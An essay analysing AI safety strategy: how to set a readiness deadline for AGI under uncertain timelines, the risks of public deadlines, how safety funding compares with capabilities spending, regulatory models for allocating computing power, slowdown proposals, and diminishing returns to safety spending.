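Suppose the AI safety field has to choose a date, T, by which to be ready for AGI. If AGI arrives before T, each year the field is late causes a loss of u, perhaps from harm that AI systems do before defences are in place. If AGI arrives after T, each year the field is early causes a loss of o. For example, a funder who spends too soon gives up investment returns and may pay for methods that are obsolete by the time anyone needs them. F(T) is the probability that AGI has arrived by T.

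Now suppose the field considers being ready one year later. With probability F(T), AGI is already there and the delay costs another u. With probability 1 − F(T), AGI has not arrived and the delay saves o. The field should keep moving the date later until the expected cost equals the expected saving:

u × F(T) = o × (1 − F(T)), which gives F(T) = o / (o + u)

The 10% date is therefore the best deadline exactly when being a year late does nine times as much harm as being a year early. The table sets o at 1 and shows three cases. Its last column is for a forecaster who gives AGI the same chance of arriving every year, about 1.05%, which comes to 10% over ten years.

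| Cost of a year's lateness (u) | Best F(T) | Best date for this forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | in 66 years |
| 9 | 10% | in 10 years |
| 99 | 1% | in just under a year |

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a vendor who must order newspapers before knowing how many she can sell. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) applies the same reasoning to weather forecasts. It is worth protecting against rain if the chance of rain is higher than the cost of protection divided by the loss that rain would cause without it. This threshold varies from one person to another. At a 10% chance of rain, a builder whose ratio is 5% should cover the site, and one whose ratio is 20% should not.

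Colbourn defends the 10% date by arguing that the whole future is at stake, but stakes that large would call for a much earlier date. If being late is a million times as bad as being early, the formula gives the date by which AGI has a one-in-a-million chance of arriving, which is practically today. It gives the 10% date only if being late is about nine times as bad, and Colbourn offers no reason to think so.

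### When any late arrival is a catastrophe

It is more reasonable to assume that each year the field is late adds to the damage for harms that build up gradually, such as AI-assisted fraud, than for an AI takeover. Once AI systems have seized control, it hardly matters whether the field was one year late or five.

Suppose instead that the loss from being ready too late is a fixed amount, L, however late the field is, and that getting ready a year sooner costs c. The extra year makes a difference only if AGI arrives during that year. The field should therefore keep moving its deadline earlier as long as L multiplied by the chance of AGI arriving in that year is greater than c. This calculation doesn't use the cumulative chance, on which Colbourn's rule depends.

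Two forecasters might both give AGI a 10% chance within ten years. One spreads it evenly, at about 1.05% a year. The other thinks AGI is at least eight years away and puts the whole 10% in the last two years, at about 5% each. Under Colbourn's rule, both forecasts mean that we are in crunch time.

Let L be 1,000 units, and suppose the field is on course to be ready in ten years. On the even forecast, each year saved is worth about 10 units. On the bunched forecast, each of the first two years saved is worth about 50 units, and any further years are worth nothing. If saving a year costs 20 units, the field should keep to its plan on the even forecast but get ready two years sooner on the bunched one. If it costs only 5 units, the field should still get ready two years sooner on the bunched forecast, but as soon as it can on the even one. Which forecast justifies more hurry therefore depends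 on the cost of saving a year.

The rule can also miss cases where hurrying is worthwhile. A forecaster who gives AGI a 3% chance within ten years, all of it in the tenth, is not in crunch time. If hastening by one year takes 20 units, she still has reason to do it, because that year is worth 30 units to her. The forecaster whose 10% chance is spread evenly over the ten years is in crunch time but has no reason to hasten at 20 units a year. Her crunch time may also last for most of her life. If ten years pass without AGI and she keeps the same yearly chance, the chance for the next ten is 10% again, and her median date for AGI is 66 years away.

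Huge stakes raise both L and c, so the arithmetic still matters however large they are. L is only the loss that being ready would prevent. If preparation cut the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 20%, L would be a tenth of what was at stake. c includes the value of the work that hastening displaces, which could have reduced the same risk at another time. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares kinds of existential-risk work only with each other, so that all the benefits are in the same units. Its comparison favours early scenarios somewhat more than their probability alone would, because there is less time for anyone to work on them.

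### Deadlines that nobody can meet

Both calculations assume that the field can choose when to be ready. If alignment needs at least fifteen more years of research regardless of spending, setting a deadline eight years away won't make it go faster. The bottom row of the table has the same problem, since hardly any serious project would be finished within a year. When the best date is earlier than the earliest possible one, the advice is just to work as quickly as is sensible, whether the formula gives 1% or 0.01%.

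An impossible deadline can still be useful if it makes people change their plans, as Colbourn did when he switched from alignment research to a treaty. A treaty would delay AGI's arrival, which lowers F(T) and gives researchers longer to prepare. With eight years left, the field could also settle for a rough method that removes part of the risk. But it may do harm by giving a company false confidence in a dangerous system.

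Nobody knows how long alignment will take, so a planner needs to estimate both when AGI might arrive and how much sooner extra effort would finish the work.

### A sharp line or a gradual response

The value of safety work doesn't jump when the chance of AGI within ten years reaches 10%. A project that helps only if AGI arrives in that time is worth about 2% more at a chance of 10.1% than at 9.9%. Tristan Cook modelled how fast funders should spend on AI safety and likewise found that small changes in the probability barely alter the best spending schedule.

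Individual decisions can have sharp thresholds when they are all-or-nothing, such as whether a student leaves a doctorate or a parliament passes a law, but the thresholds differ between decisions. A funder might have one project that becomes worthwhile at a 2% chance of early AGI, another at 13% and a third at 40%. As her probability rises, she adds them one at a time, and with hundreds of projects her total spending rises almost smoothly. Cotton-Barratt divides the future into AI that comes within two decades and AI that comes later, but he calls the cut-off somewhat arbitrary. He suggests that the field might run separate efforts for early and late arrival instead of looking for one strategy that suits both.

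The best defence of a sharp threshold is that it helps people communicate and act together. "Do slightly more as the probability rises" is hard to put in a headline or an international agreement, and it gives everyone an excuse to wait. If many people have agreed beforehand to act at 10%, each can expect the others to join in. Colbourn seems to have had something like this in mind in 2022, when he told Schubert that it would be enough for a growing number of knowledgeable people to think the chance was probably close to 10%.

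Experiments on climate cooperation give this defence some support. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) put 240 people into groups of six and gave each player $40. Over ten rounds, the players chose how much to pay into a common fund. If the fund ended below a threshold, everyone lost 90% of the money they had kept.

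| What the group knew about the threshold | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| It was exactly $120 | 90% |
| It was somewhere from $0 to $240 | 42% |
| Halfway through, the range narrowed to $84–$156 | 38% |
| Halfway through, the range narrowed to $108–$132 | 61% |

The last improvement, from 42% to 61%, was not statistically significant with only ten groups in each condition. Groups that knew the threshold, or learned it to within 10%, paid in about as much as they had pledged. The others paid in less than they had pledged. In earlier experiments, people cooperated better with an uncertain threshold than with none.

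The game is an imperfect analogy for Colbourn's line, because players lost money if they missed the threshold, while AGI risk doesn't change suddenly when a forecast moves from 9% to 11%. The dates by which forecasters give AGI-like events a 10% chance are also spread over about a decade, which brings back much of the uncertainty that spoiled cooperation in the game. Nearly every published forecast is now past the line, so people can no longer use it to decide when to start.

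The experiment gives better support to Colbourn's complaint that people plan around the median. When the threshold was somewhere from $108 to $132, a group could guarantee its safety by paying in $132, or $22 a player. Only 20% of the groups did, and the average payment was a little over $120 a group, the midpoint of the range. If everyone paid exactly $20, each player had an even chance of keeping $20 or $2, an average of $11. If everyone had paid $2 more, each would have kept $18 for certain. Newsvendors in experiments make a similar mistake by ordering too close to average demand. People who hear that AGI will probably arrive around 2040 may well do the same and prepare for 2040.

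### When the named year passes

If a forecast correctly gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by a certain date, that date will pass without AGI nine times out of ten. A campaigner who announces three such deadlines in a row has a 73% chance of seeing all three pass without AGI. Colbourn's latest deadline is the end of December 2026.

If a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by a certain date and it doesn't arrive, that is only weak evidence against the forecaster. It shifts the odds by a factor of just 1.1 in favour of a sceptic who had given AGI a 1% chance by then. The public may judge the forecaster much more harshly. Cotton-Barratt expects that when an unlikely event fails to happen, people will usually conclude that it never had a real chance. He worries that if the field seems confident that AI is coming soon and turns out to be wrong, it will find it harder to get attention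 for later dates, though he thinks it can guard against this.

Climate campaigners have already tried something close to Colbourn's approach. In 2018 the United Nations' climate science panel, the IPCC, concluded that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. Headlines turned the early end of that range into a warning that the world had twelve years left. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, grant that the deadline helped create a sense of urgency and a youth movement. But they fear that people will stop trusting climate science if the predicted disaster doesn't arrive on time. They also expect policymakers facing a tight deadline to neglect fairness and sustainability and to look for ways to extend the deadline.

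Their essay argues its case without measuring what the deadline did. Part of it also applies less well to AGI. Climate damage mostly builds up gradually, so it is misleading to picture it as a cliff edge, but an AI takeover could be one. The problem of what to do once the deadline passes applies to both. In 2017 seven prominent climate figures wrote in *Nature* that the Paris temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions did not start to fall after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) appeared when that deadline arrived and raised the question of what came next. Someone who had taken the deadline literally might have concluded either that the warning was false or that it was too late to bother.

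AI forecasters have had similar trouble without setting a deadline. The AI Futures Project complained of misleading headlines after it revised the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. Several newspapers had compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that 2027 was only a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had later dates, but few people will remember that from the headline. The forecasters had stressed their uncertainty several times in the scenario and have since added a paragraph about it to the foreword.

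Research on weather warnings gives a rough idea of how much false alarms matter:

- Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas of the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29% more people, other things being equal.
- *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the false-alarm rate in people's own counties did not predict whether they took shelter.
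- Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which people decided whether to salt roads before a possible freeze. They were less likely to follow advice when 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64% were. The effect was moderate.

The casualty figures are better evidence than survey answers because they count deaths, though areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms do some damage but don't make people ignore warnings altogether. A missed AGI date could do more damage than one false tornado warning, because people who hear tornado warnings every year also see some of them come true. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open with the public, which can reduce scepticism. If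 AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by a given date, being open would mean saying from the start that it probably won't arrive by then.

### Training, exhaustion and emergency thinking

The people who take a deadline most seriously may lose credibility and also give up work they would probably have had time to finish. A student might abandon a five-year doctorate, for example, although the chance of AGI arriving before she finishes is only about 5% if the 10% is spread evenly over the ten years, and zero if it all falls in the last five.

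Anna Salamon (2022), in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, argues that the right response depends on how long the emergency will last. Skipping sleep may make sense for someone with five hours to fix a problem, but not for someone with a year. People can also skip exercise, spend their savings and try their friends' patience for a while, but they then have to make up for it. Salamon thought the period of greatest AI risk might be only a couple of years away or more than thirty. The forecaster who assumes a constant yearly chance of AGI could be in crunch time for decades, and would have to live almost normally throughout.

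Salamon puts more weight on whether people know what to do. A homeowner who will lose her house unless she pays the mortgage can sensibly work long hours at a dull job, because she knows the money will solve the problem. Salamon thinks nobody understands AI risk nearly that well. She has seen people exhaust themselves in machine-learning internships they took because of AI risk, and thinks many would have helped at least as much, even over five years, by building general abilities. If she is right, an earlier AGI date is not by itself a good reason to give up building them.

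Emergencies can also distort judgment. In a comment under the post, Salamon suggests that claims of emergency spread partly because they are urgent, whether or not they are true, and that people decide worse in a hurry, which is why con artists rush their victims. A reader who reviewed the post admitted to being drawn to emergencies because they remove hard choices. But most decisions in AI safety are more like those of a funder, who has to weigh one project against another, than those of someone putting out a fire.

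Salamon gives an example from her own life. Around 2016 she wanted a child but decided to wait, because she expected AGI soon and thought she could help make it safe. She checked the decision carefully with herself and with friends, and for several years it seemed to have worked. Later she fell into a kind of depression in which she struggled to care about anything, which she attributes partly to that choice.

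Her evidence is mostly personal observation, and she describes some of her conclusions as hard to justify. She also thinks an emergency can help people by prompting them to drop pointless habits and attempt more ambitious work. Rob Bensinger replied that many people need nearly the opposite advice, because they ask too little of themselves and could do much harder things without breaking down. He also objected to treating AI risk and ordinary life as separate matters, since a parent saving for a child's education has a reason to care whether the child lives to use it. Both could be right about different people, but all of those people would hear the same public deadline.

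### People who have not prepared at all

Most of the world is unlikely to overreact to AGI. A warning that would exhaust a committed researcher might only lead a finance ministry to hold its first meeting on the subject. Advice to stay calm could do harm if the ministry's officials took it as permission to do nothing.

People may also prepare too little for early dates. Cotton-Barratt points out that people hate to look foolish, and that it is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will probably seem a waste afterwards. He thought this was likely to outweigh people's preference for working on dangers that feel close and concrete. He was writing in 2015, when almost everyone expected AI to come later, and the bias is probably much weaker now among people who work on AI safety. It may still be strong among officials, who can expect more blame for an expensive false alarm than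 credit for preventing a disaster.

Taking early AGI seriously doesn't require emergency behaviour. *Are you saying we should panic?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for one of the most drastic AI policies, preventing superintelligence altogether. But it rejects panic and calls for level heads and for government officials who take the problem seriously.

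Many useful first steps are also cheap. Suppose a government could spend $10 million on an emergency plan that would prevent $10 billion of harm if AGI arrived within ten years. The plan costs 0.1% of the harm it would prevent, so it is worth paying for at any probability above 0.1%. A minister who put the probability at 1%, a tenth of Colbourn's figure, would still have good reason to fund it.

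## Spending on alignment compared with spending on capabilities

In 2022 Colbourn wanted alignment to get 100 to 1,000 times more resources, and ideally more than capabilities, but he gave no figures for spending on either. Companies have since published some of their accounts, which makes a rough comparison possible. Two AI companies alone spend about 25 times as much on computing power for research as philanthropists give to AI safety.

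### The size of the safety field

In 2025 organisations concerned with AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of them did technical research, and the rest worked on policy, advocacy and similar matters. These totals are rough because they come from a list of about 110 organisations and an estimate of the relevant staff at each. They miss many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without using the label, and they include people who mostly study other questions. For example, the list includes ten researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but someone who works there counted about 18. It also includes 25 at a Cambridge centre where a member thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant.

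The most complete tally of AI safety funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform where donors fund public proposals. The 13 funders it covers gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. The 2026 total is too high for AI safety alone, because more than half of it is the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving has set aside for all catastrophic risks, and some money is counted twice because one funder gave it to another. The total also includes an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of these grants by November. A fair working figure for 2026 is $1.5 billion.

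Government spending is harder to add up. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million, but companies and charities supply part of it. In the United States, AI Forge, run by the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers awards of about $1.5 million for a year of university research. Grants of this size add little to the total, though the budgets of the government testing bodies would add more.

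Company safety teams are the largest gap in the tally. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety. The share was 12% for research that AI systems carried out themselves. Both figures are somewhat low because Anthropic counted work as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally.

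### What companies spend on capabilities

No company publishes a total for capabilities. The nearest thing is spending on computing power for research, which outsiders have to piece together.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. This includes computing power used to serve customers. About half of the company's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development, and the same share in 2026 would be about $25 billion.

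*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) draws on Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public. The company spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of the year. The other 73% or more covers research, free users and the company's own use of its models. If research took between half and 73% of compute spending, it cost $11 billion to $16 billion a year at the second-quarter rate.

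The two companies therefore spend about $40 billion a year in total on research computing. This figure includes a little safety work, but it leaves out salaries and all spending by Google, Meta and Chinese developers, so capabilities spending across the industry must be considerably higher.

The same accounts suggest that, if the sample week was typical, Anthropic's 6% comes to between $0.7 billion and $1 billion a year, more than all 13 philanthropic funders together gave in 2025. Estimates of the world's safety effort that only add up grants leave this spending out. Even so, Anthropic gave capabilities about 16 times as much of its research computing as it gave safety.

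A 2023 comparison estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers and at least 100,000 people working on capabilities, a ratio of more than 300 to one. The capabilities figure was a guess based on the 30,000 people who attended a single machine-learning conference, so it included many researchers whose work had little to do with AGI. The number of technical safety researchers has doubled since 2023. Headcounts have also become a worse measure of research effort because AI agents now do some of the work. According to Soni, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026.

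Counting publications doesn't reliably measure how much of AI companies' research is on safety either. Commenters on *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* objected that companies publish very little of the research that improves their best models, so safety makes up a larger share of their published research than of all the research they do.

### What 10, 100 and 1,000 times would buy

The table starts from $1.5 billion of safety funding and $40 billion of research computing. Its last column shows how long a $100 billion fund would last, ignoring investment returns.

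| Yearly safety funding | Share of the two companies' research computing | How long $100 billion would last |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion (2026) | 4% | 67 years |
| $15 billion (10 times) | 38% | nearly 7 years |
| $40 billion (parity) | 100% | 2.5 years |
| $150 billion (100 times) | 375% | 8 months |
| $1.5 trillion (1,000 times) | 3,750% | 24 days |

A tenfold increase would leave safety spending well below capabilities spending, and a hundredfold increase would make it almost four times as large. A thousandfold increase would cost 30 times OpenAI's computing budget for 2026. Colbourn's range made more sense in 2022, when the safety field was much smaller.

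A fund of $100 billion is near the top of what safety philanthropists might have. Estimates of their potential capital run from about $40 billion to about $100 billion, mostly in Anthropic shares that their owners cannot yet freely sell. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) cites Nan Ransohoff's larger estimate of roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets, which could support $37 billion to $100 billion of giving a year. But the donors have yet to decide how much of that will go to other causes, such as global health.

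Philanthropists could therefore pay for a tenfold increase for several years. They could match the two companies for a year or two at most, and probably not even that, because the companies' spending is rising. If spending on research computing tripled again, as OpenAI's total compute spending did this year, matching them in 2027 would cost $120 billion. Whether the field could turn even the tenfold sum into useful research depends on how fast returns fall.

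### Who can change the ratio

The safety field directly controls only $1.5 billion and would need another $38.5 billion a year to match spending on capabilities by itself. The companies could equalize the two by moving about $19 billion of research computing from capabilities to alignment, because each dollar moved would add to one and subtract from the other, narrowing the gap by two dollars.

Smaller shifts would matter too. If OpenAI and Anthropic moved five percentage points of their research computing into safety, that would be worth about $2 billion a year, more than all philanthropic funding for AI safety. If a $100 million campaign for a law had a 5% chance of producing this shift, its expected yield would be $100 million of safety computing a year. It would pay for itself in the first year if computing inside companies were as useful as grants. That is a big assumption, because companies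 choose the research and may prefer work that helps them sell products. Still, Colbourn's demand for parity makes more sense when directed at companies and governments than as a target for donors.

### Pledges and proposals for a fixed share

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, after both team leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

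The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. Epoch AI estimates that the company's data-centre capacity grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been about 2% of the total two years later. To keep pace with capabilities, a pledge would have to cover a share of each year's computing power.

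In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called in *Science* for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A third of $40 billion is about $13 billion, nearly nine times the philanthropic total, and would still leave capabilities with twice as much as safety. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of the proposed share, though the two shares measure somewhat different things. The US government has not imposed a minimum for safety. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies joined a White House accord under which they monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and outside auditors check the controls. Gan notes that the accord sets aside no computing power for safety research.

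The most drastic recent proposal is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026. One of its options would require companies to devote at least 70% of their computing power to serving outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. Safety would then get at least five times as much as capabilities, which would more than meet Colbourn's ideal. Much of the change would come from the cut to capabilities. The group developed its ideas in about a week and calls them tentative.

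Checking such a rule would be difficult. Gan quotes Anthropic as saying it plans its computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and the 6% figure relies on best-effort labels for a single week. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to let outside evaluators verify such figures and says it expects them to shift if companies coordinate on slowing down.

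### A model of how much safety research to fund

None of these proposals derives its percentage from a calculation. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to calculate how a regulator should divide one company's computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Without regulation, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. The company takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates programming to AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task, with a 75% chance of losing control of AI during that time. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan does not present them as forecasts.

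Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which makes everything that comes later less dangerous:

danger per month = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a system of a given capability around for a month, and k is the danger of each step up in capability, however quickly the company takes it. Both grow as AI becomes more capable. Adding about 0.69 to S halves all later danger, and this takes about eight months if safety gets its usual 5% of computing power. Doubling that share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, because Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share.

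The regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe within two limits. No capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the company. In the main case, the services customers lose must also be worth no more than 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months.

Extra computing power for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. Gan's condition compares how much danger each source removes for every unit of service that customers lose. Capability research should contribute when

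danger removed by cutting research ÷ services lost > danger removed by cutting customers' share ÷ services lost

At the main case's allocation, a unit taken from capability research removes 25% more danger than a unit taken from customers, because slower progress gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new level of capability. But cutting research also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that becomes free when the research is finished. Taking the unit from customers removes 0.084 of danger per unit of service lost. Taking it from research removes less (0.062) if customers could use all of the freed computing power, and more (0.111) if they could use none of it.

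If the shares of computing power stay fixed and customers can use any that becomes free, the regulator raises the safety share from 5% to about 15%, taking all of the increase from customers. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. The chance falls to 51% if the regulator instead puts more than a third of computing power into safety at the start and lowers that share in steps to 5% by the halfway point. If the risk starts at 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. At this budget, also letting the regulator cut capability research lowers the 51% by less than one percentage point.

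Even at a 75% chance of catastrophe, the fixed rule leaves capability research with more than three times as much computing power as safety. Safety can get the larger share if the public will accept much larger losses. When customers may lose 69% of their services, one of Gan's fixed rules gives safety 41.5% and capability research 36.5%. An equal split has no special status in the model, and the best ratio depends heavily on how much people are willing to give up.

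Gan also applies the condition to Anthropic's accounts. If capability research takes more than about 64% of computing power, cutting it is the better choice no matter how much computing power customers could use later. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending went to something other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra safety research should use resources taken from capability research. This conclusion is shaky because the 73% includes free users and internal use, and the true research share could be below 64%.

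The fall in risk depends even more on how productive safety research is assumed to be. Gan sets this productivity so that a one-year pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If safety research were only a quarter as productive, the risk without regulation would be 98%, and roughly the same fixed rule would lower it only to 97%. The main case also assumes that the danger ends when the company reaches its final system. These assumptions are good reasons to distrust the model's percentages, though its comparison of the two sources is less sensitive to them.

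### Safety work that speeds up capabilities

Some alignment research also makes AI more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers like those rated highly. Researchers developed this technique partly as an alignment method, and it helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. A funder who pays for work like this may bring AGI closer.

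Gan tests a version of the model in which a unit of safety computing does a fifth as much for capabilities as a unit of capability research. Raising safety's share from 5% to 14.5% then helps capabilities as much as adding about two percentage points to capability research's 50% share, which speeds up progress by about 2%. The harm is small, with the chance of catastrophe ending at 58.7% instead of 58.1%.

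The AI Futures Project also assumes that a fifth of safety spending spills over into capabilities, but the effect is much larger under its proposal. If safety gets 25% of computing power and capabilities get 5%, the spillover adds the equivalent of another 5% to capabilities, doubling the effective effort. This objection therefore matters little for an ordinary increase in safety funding but a great deal for a policy that nearly stops capabilities work. Nobody has measured the actual fraction, and it surely varies between projects.

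The group expects most research to mix safety and capabilities in ways a regulator would struggle to separate. It suggests making companies publish the results and most of the code from their safety computing. A company that used this computing power to improve its models would then bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant. The group would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raise it to 25% once the rule seemed to work.

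A philanthropist can more easily favour projects with little commercial use. Researchers disagree about how much this would limit safety research. Some think they can make most of the important advances with theory or old models such as GPT-2, while others think they need the most capable systems.

### Slowing capabilities instead

In reply to an essay by Ord on planning for uncertain AGI dates, a reader argued that too much effort goes into solving alignment and too little into delaying AGI. The sooner AGI comes, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment first, so alignment work is less appealing in the case that worries Colbourn most. The reader thought pausing AI was the best response to short timelines, but granted that a pause might be hard to achieve. The reader had also seen almost no research on how to solve AI's other problems if AGI came soon.

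If AGI is five years away, the field's 1,100 people have 5,500 working years left before it arrives. Doubling the field today would add another 5,500, and so would delaying AGI by five years. Delay has the advantage of giving the extra years to people who are already trained, and it would give governments more time as well. It would also postpone any benefits from AGI.

But delay is worth much less if nobody uses the time well. In Gan's model, slowing research stops adding to safety when safety research is less than about 16% as productive as in the main case. If safety research produced no knowledge, moving computing power into it from capabilities would raise the danger, because the world would spend longer with each dangerous system. Funding alignment and slowing capabilities therefore support each other, so a field that dropped alignment to campaign for a pause would make the pause less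 valuable.

The reader's case is strongest if the field spends very little on slowing AI, and there are signs that this is changing. According to Manifund, Jaan Tallinn, who helps fund the Survival and Flourishing Fund, counts restricting AI among his priorities, with measures such as speed limits and off-switches. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both urged a slower pace, though Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that they disagreed about how to achieve it. President Trump rejected the idea of new rules.

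A slowdown need not be a complete halt. Besides minimum shares, the AI Futures Project describes three ways for a government to impose one:

- It could pause all improvement of the most capable models, for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
- It could let companies use only older models, perhaps at least nine months old, to help with AI research.
- It could set a limit on existential risk, such as 1% a month, and have independent assessors judge whether each company stays below it.

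The group prefers the risk limit in principle because companies could go faster whenever they showed it was safe. But the limit depends on subjective judgments, so a government could more easily misuse it against a company it disliked. A fixed share of computing power is cruder but treats every company alike.

A common objection is that China would overtake the United States if it slowed down. The group answers that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they make some of their progress by training on the outputs of American models or stealing American methods. That is probably true up to a point, but it would give the United States only limited extra time, and the group wants any domestic slowdown to become international as early as possible.

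Advocates of slowing also disagree about when to do it. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when AI is most dangerous and can do much of the safety research. It criticises fixed shares for gaining most of their time too early. Gan finds that cuts to capability research do most good near the start, because an early delay postpones every later danger and gives safety knowledge longer to accumulate. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will make safety research much more productive. Gan's main case assumes that a month of safety work adds as much knowledge at the start as at the end. If late months add many times more, an early slowdown uses up time that would be better saved for later.

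## How fast the returns to extra safety spending fall

A tenfold increase in safety funding would probably buy much less than ten times as much research. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given input yields. A simple one for safety research is

research output per year = (spending per year)^η

Here η (eta) is the returns exponent. If it is 1, doubling spending doubles output. If it is below 1, each further dollar adds less than the one before.

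### An exponent of 0.3

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) puts η at 0.3, with a 90% interval from 0.1 to 0.6. These figures are Tristan Cook's guesses, and his co-author did not necessarily endorse them. Cook had thought about each of the model's inputs for "at least five minutes", sometimes no longer.

| Increase in spending | Output at η = 0.1 | Output at η = 0.3 | Output at η = 0.6 |
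|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.07 times | 1.23 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 100 times | 1.6 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1,000 times | 2 times | 8 times | 63 times |

Colbourn wanted 100 to 1,000 times more resources for alignment. At Cook's central guess, that increase would produce about four to eight times as much research a year. With an exponent of 0.1, a thousandfold increase would only double it.

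An exponent of 0.3 also implies that the best 20% of a year's spending produces about 60% of its output. Cook suggested that citation counts or ratings of posts on an alignment research forum could give a better estimate. Gan assumes an exponent of 1/2, at which 100 times the computing power speeds up progress tenfold, but for capability research rather than safety research.

Past growth offers a rough check. Cook and Corlouer put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk at $80 million in 2021. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025, about 4.4 times as much, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The field's full-time staff grew 2.75-fold between 2022 and 2025. If everyone produced the same amount, the exponent would be about 0.7. But the years don't quite match, other funders paid for many of those staff, and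 a headcount doesn't measure whether people in a larger field duplicate work or do weaker work. The true exponent could easily be lower.

Cook and Corlouer treat influence over AI developers and policy separately from research. Cook guesses an exponent of 0.2 for influence, which means a hundredfold increase in spending buys about 2.5 times as much. This may be too optimistic for a sudden increase, because the formula doesn't account for extra money doing harm. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects newly rich employees of AI companies to find only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington that can use their money. He fears that they will overextend these organisations and provoke a backlash. Some candidates have already stopped commenting on AI because of high-profile spending by the industry.

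### Duplicated work and the best projects

Suppose one team has a 50% chance of solving a problem this year. A second team working independently raises the chance to 75%, and a third raises it to 87.5%. Each team costs the same, but the first adds 50 percentage points, the second 25 and the third 12.5.

Duplication is more likely if new researchers crowd into the same kind of work. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, offered places to 126 people for summer 2026. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 107 of them had chosen the empirical track, 36 theory and 20 technical governance (applicants could choose several). This is only weak evidence of duplication, since two empirical researchers can run different experiments. A team that repeats another's experiment may also catch a mistake.

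Returns also fall if funders pay for the best projects first. How quickly they fall depends on whether new projects appear as the money grows, and recently they have. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) writes that he struggled to find worthy applications when he recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021. By 2024 there were plenty, and in 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support.

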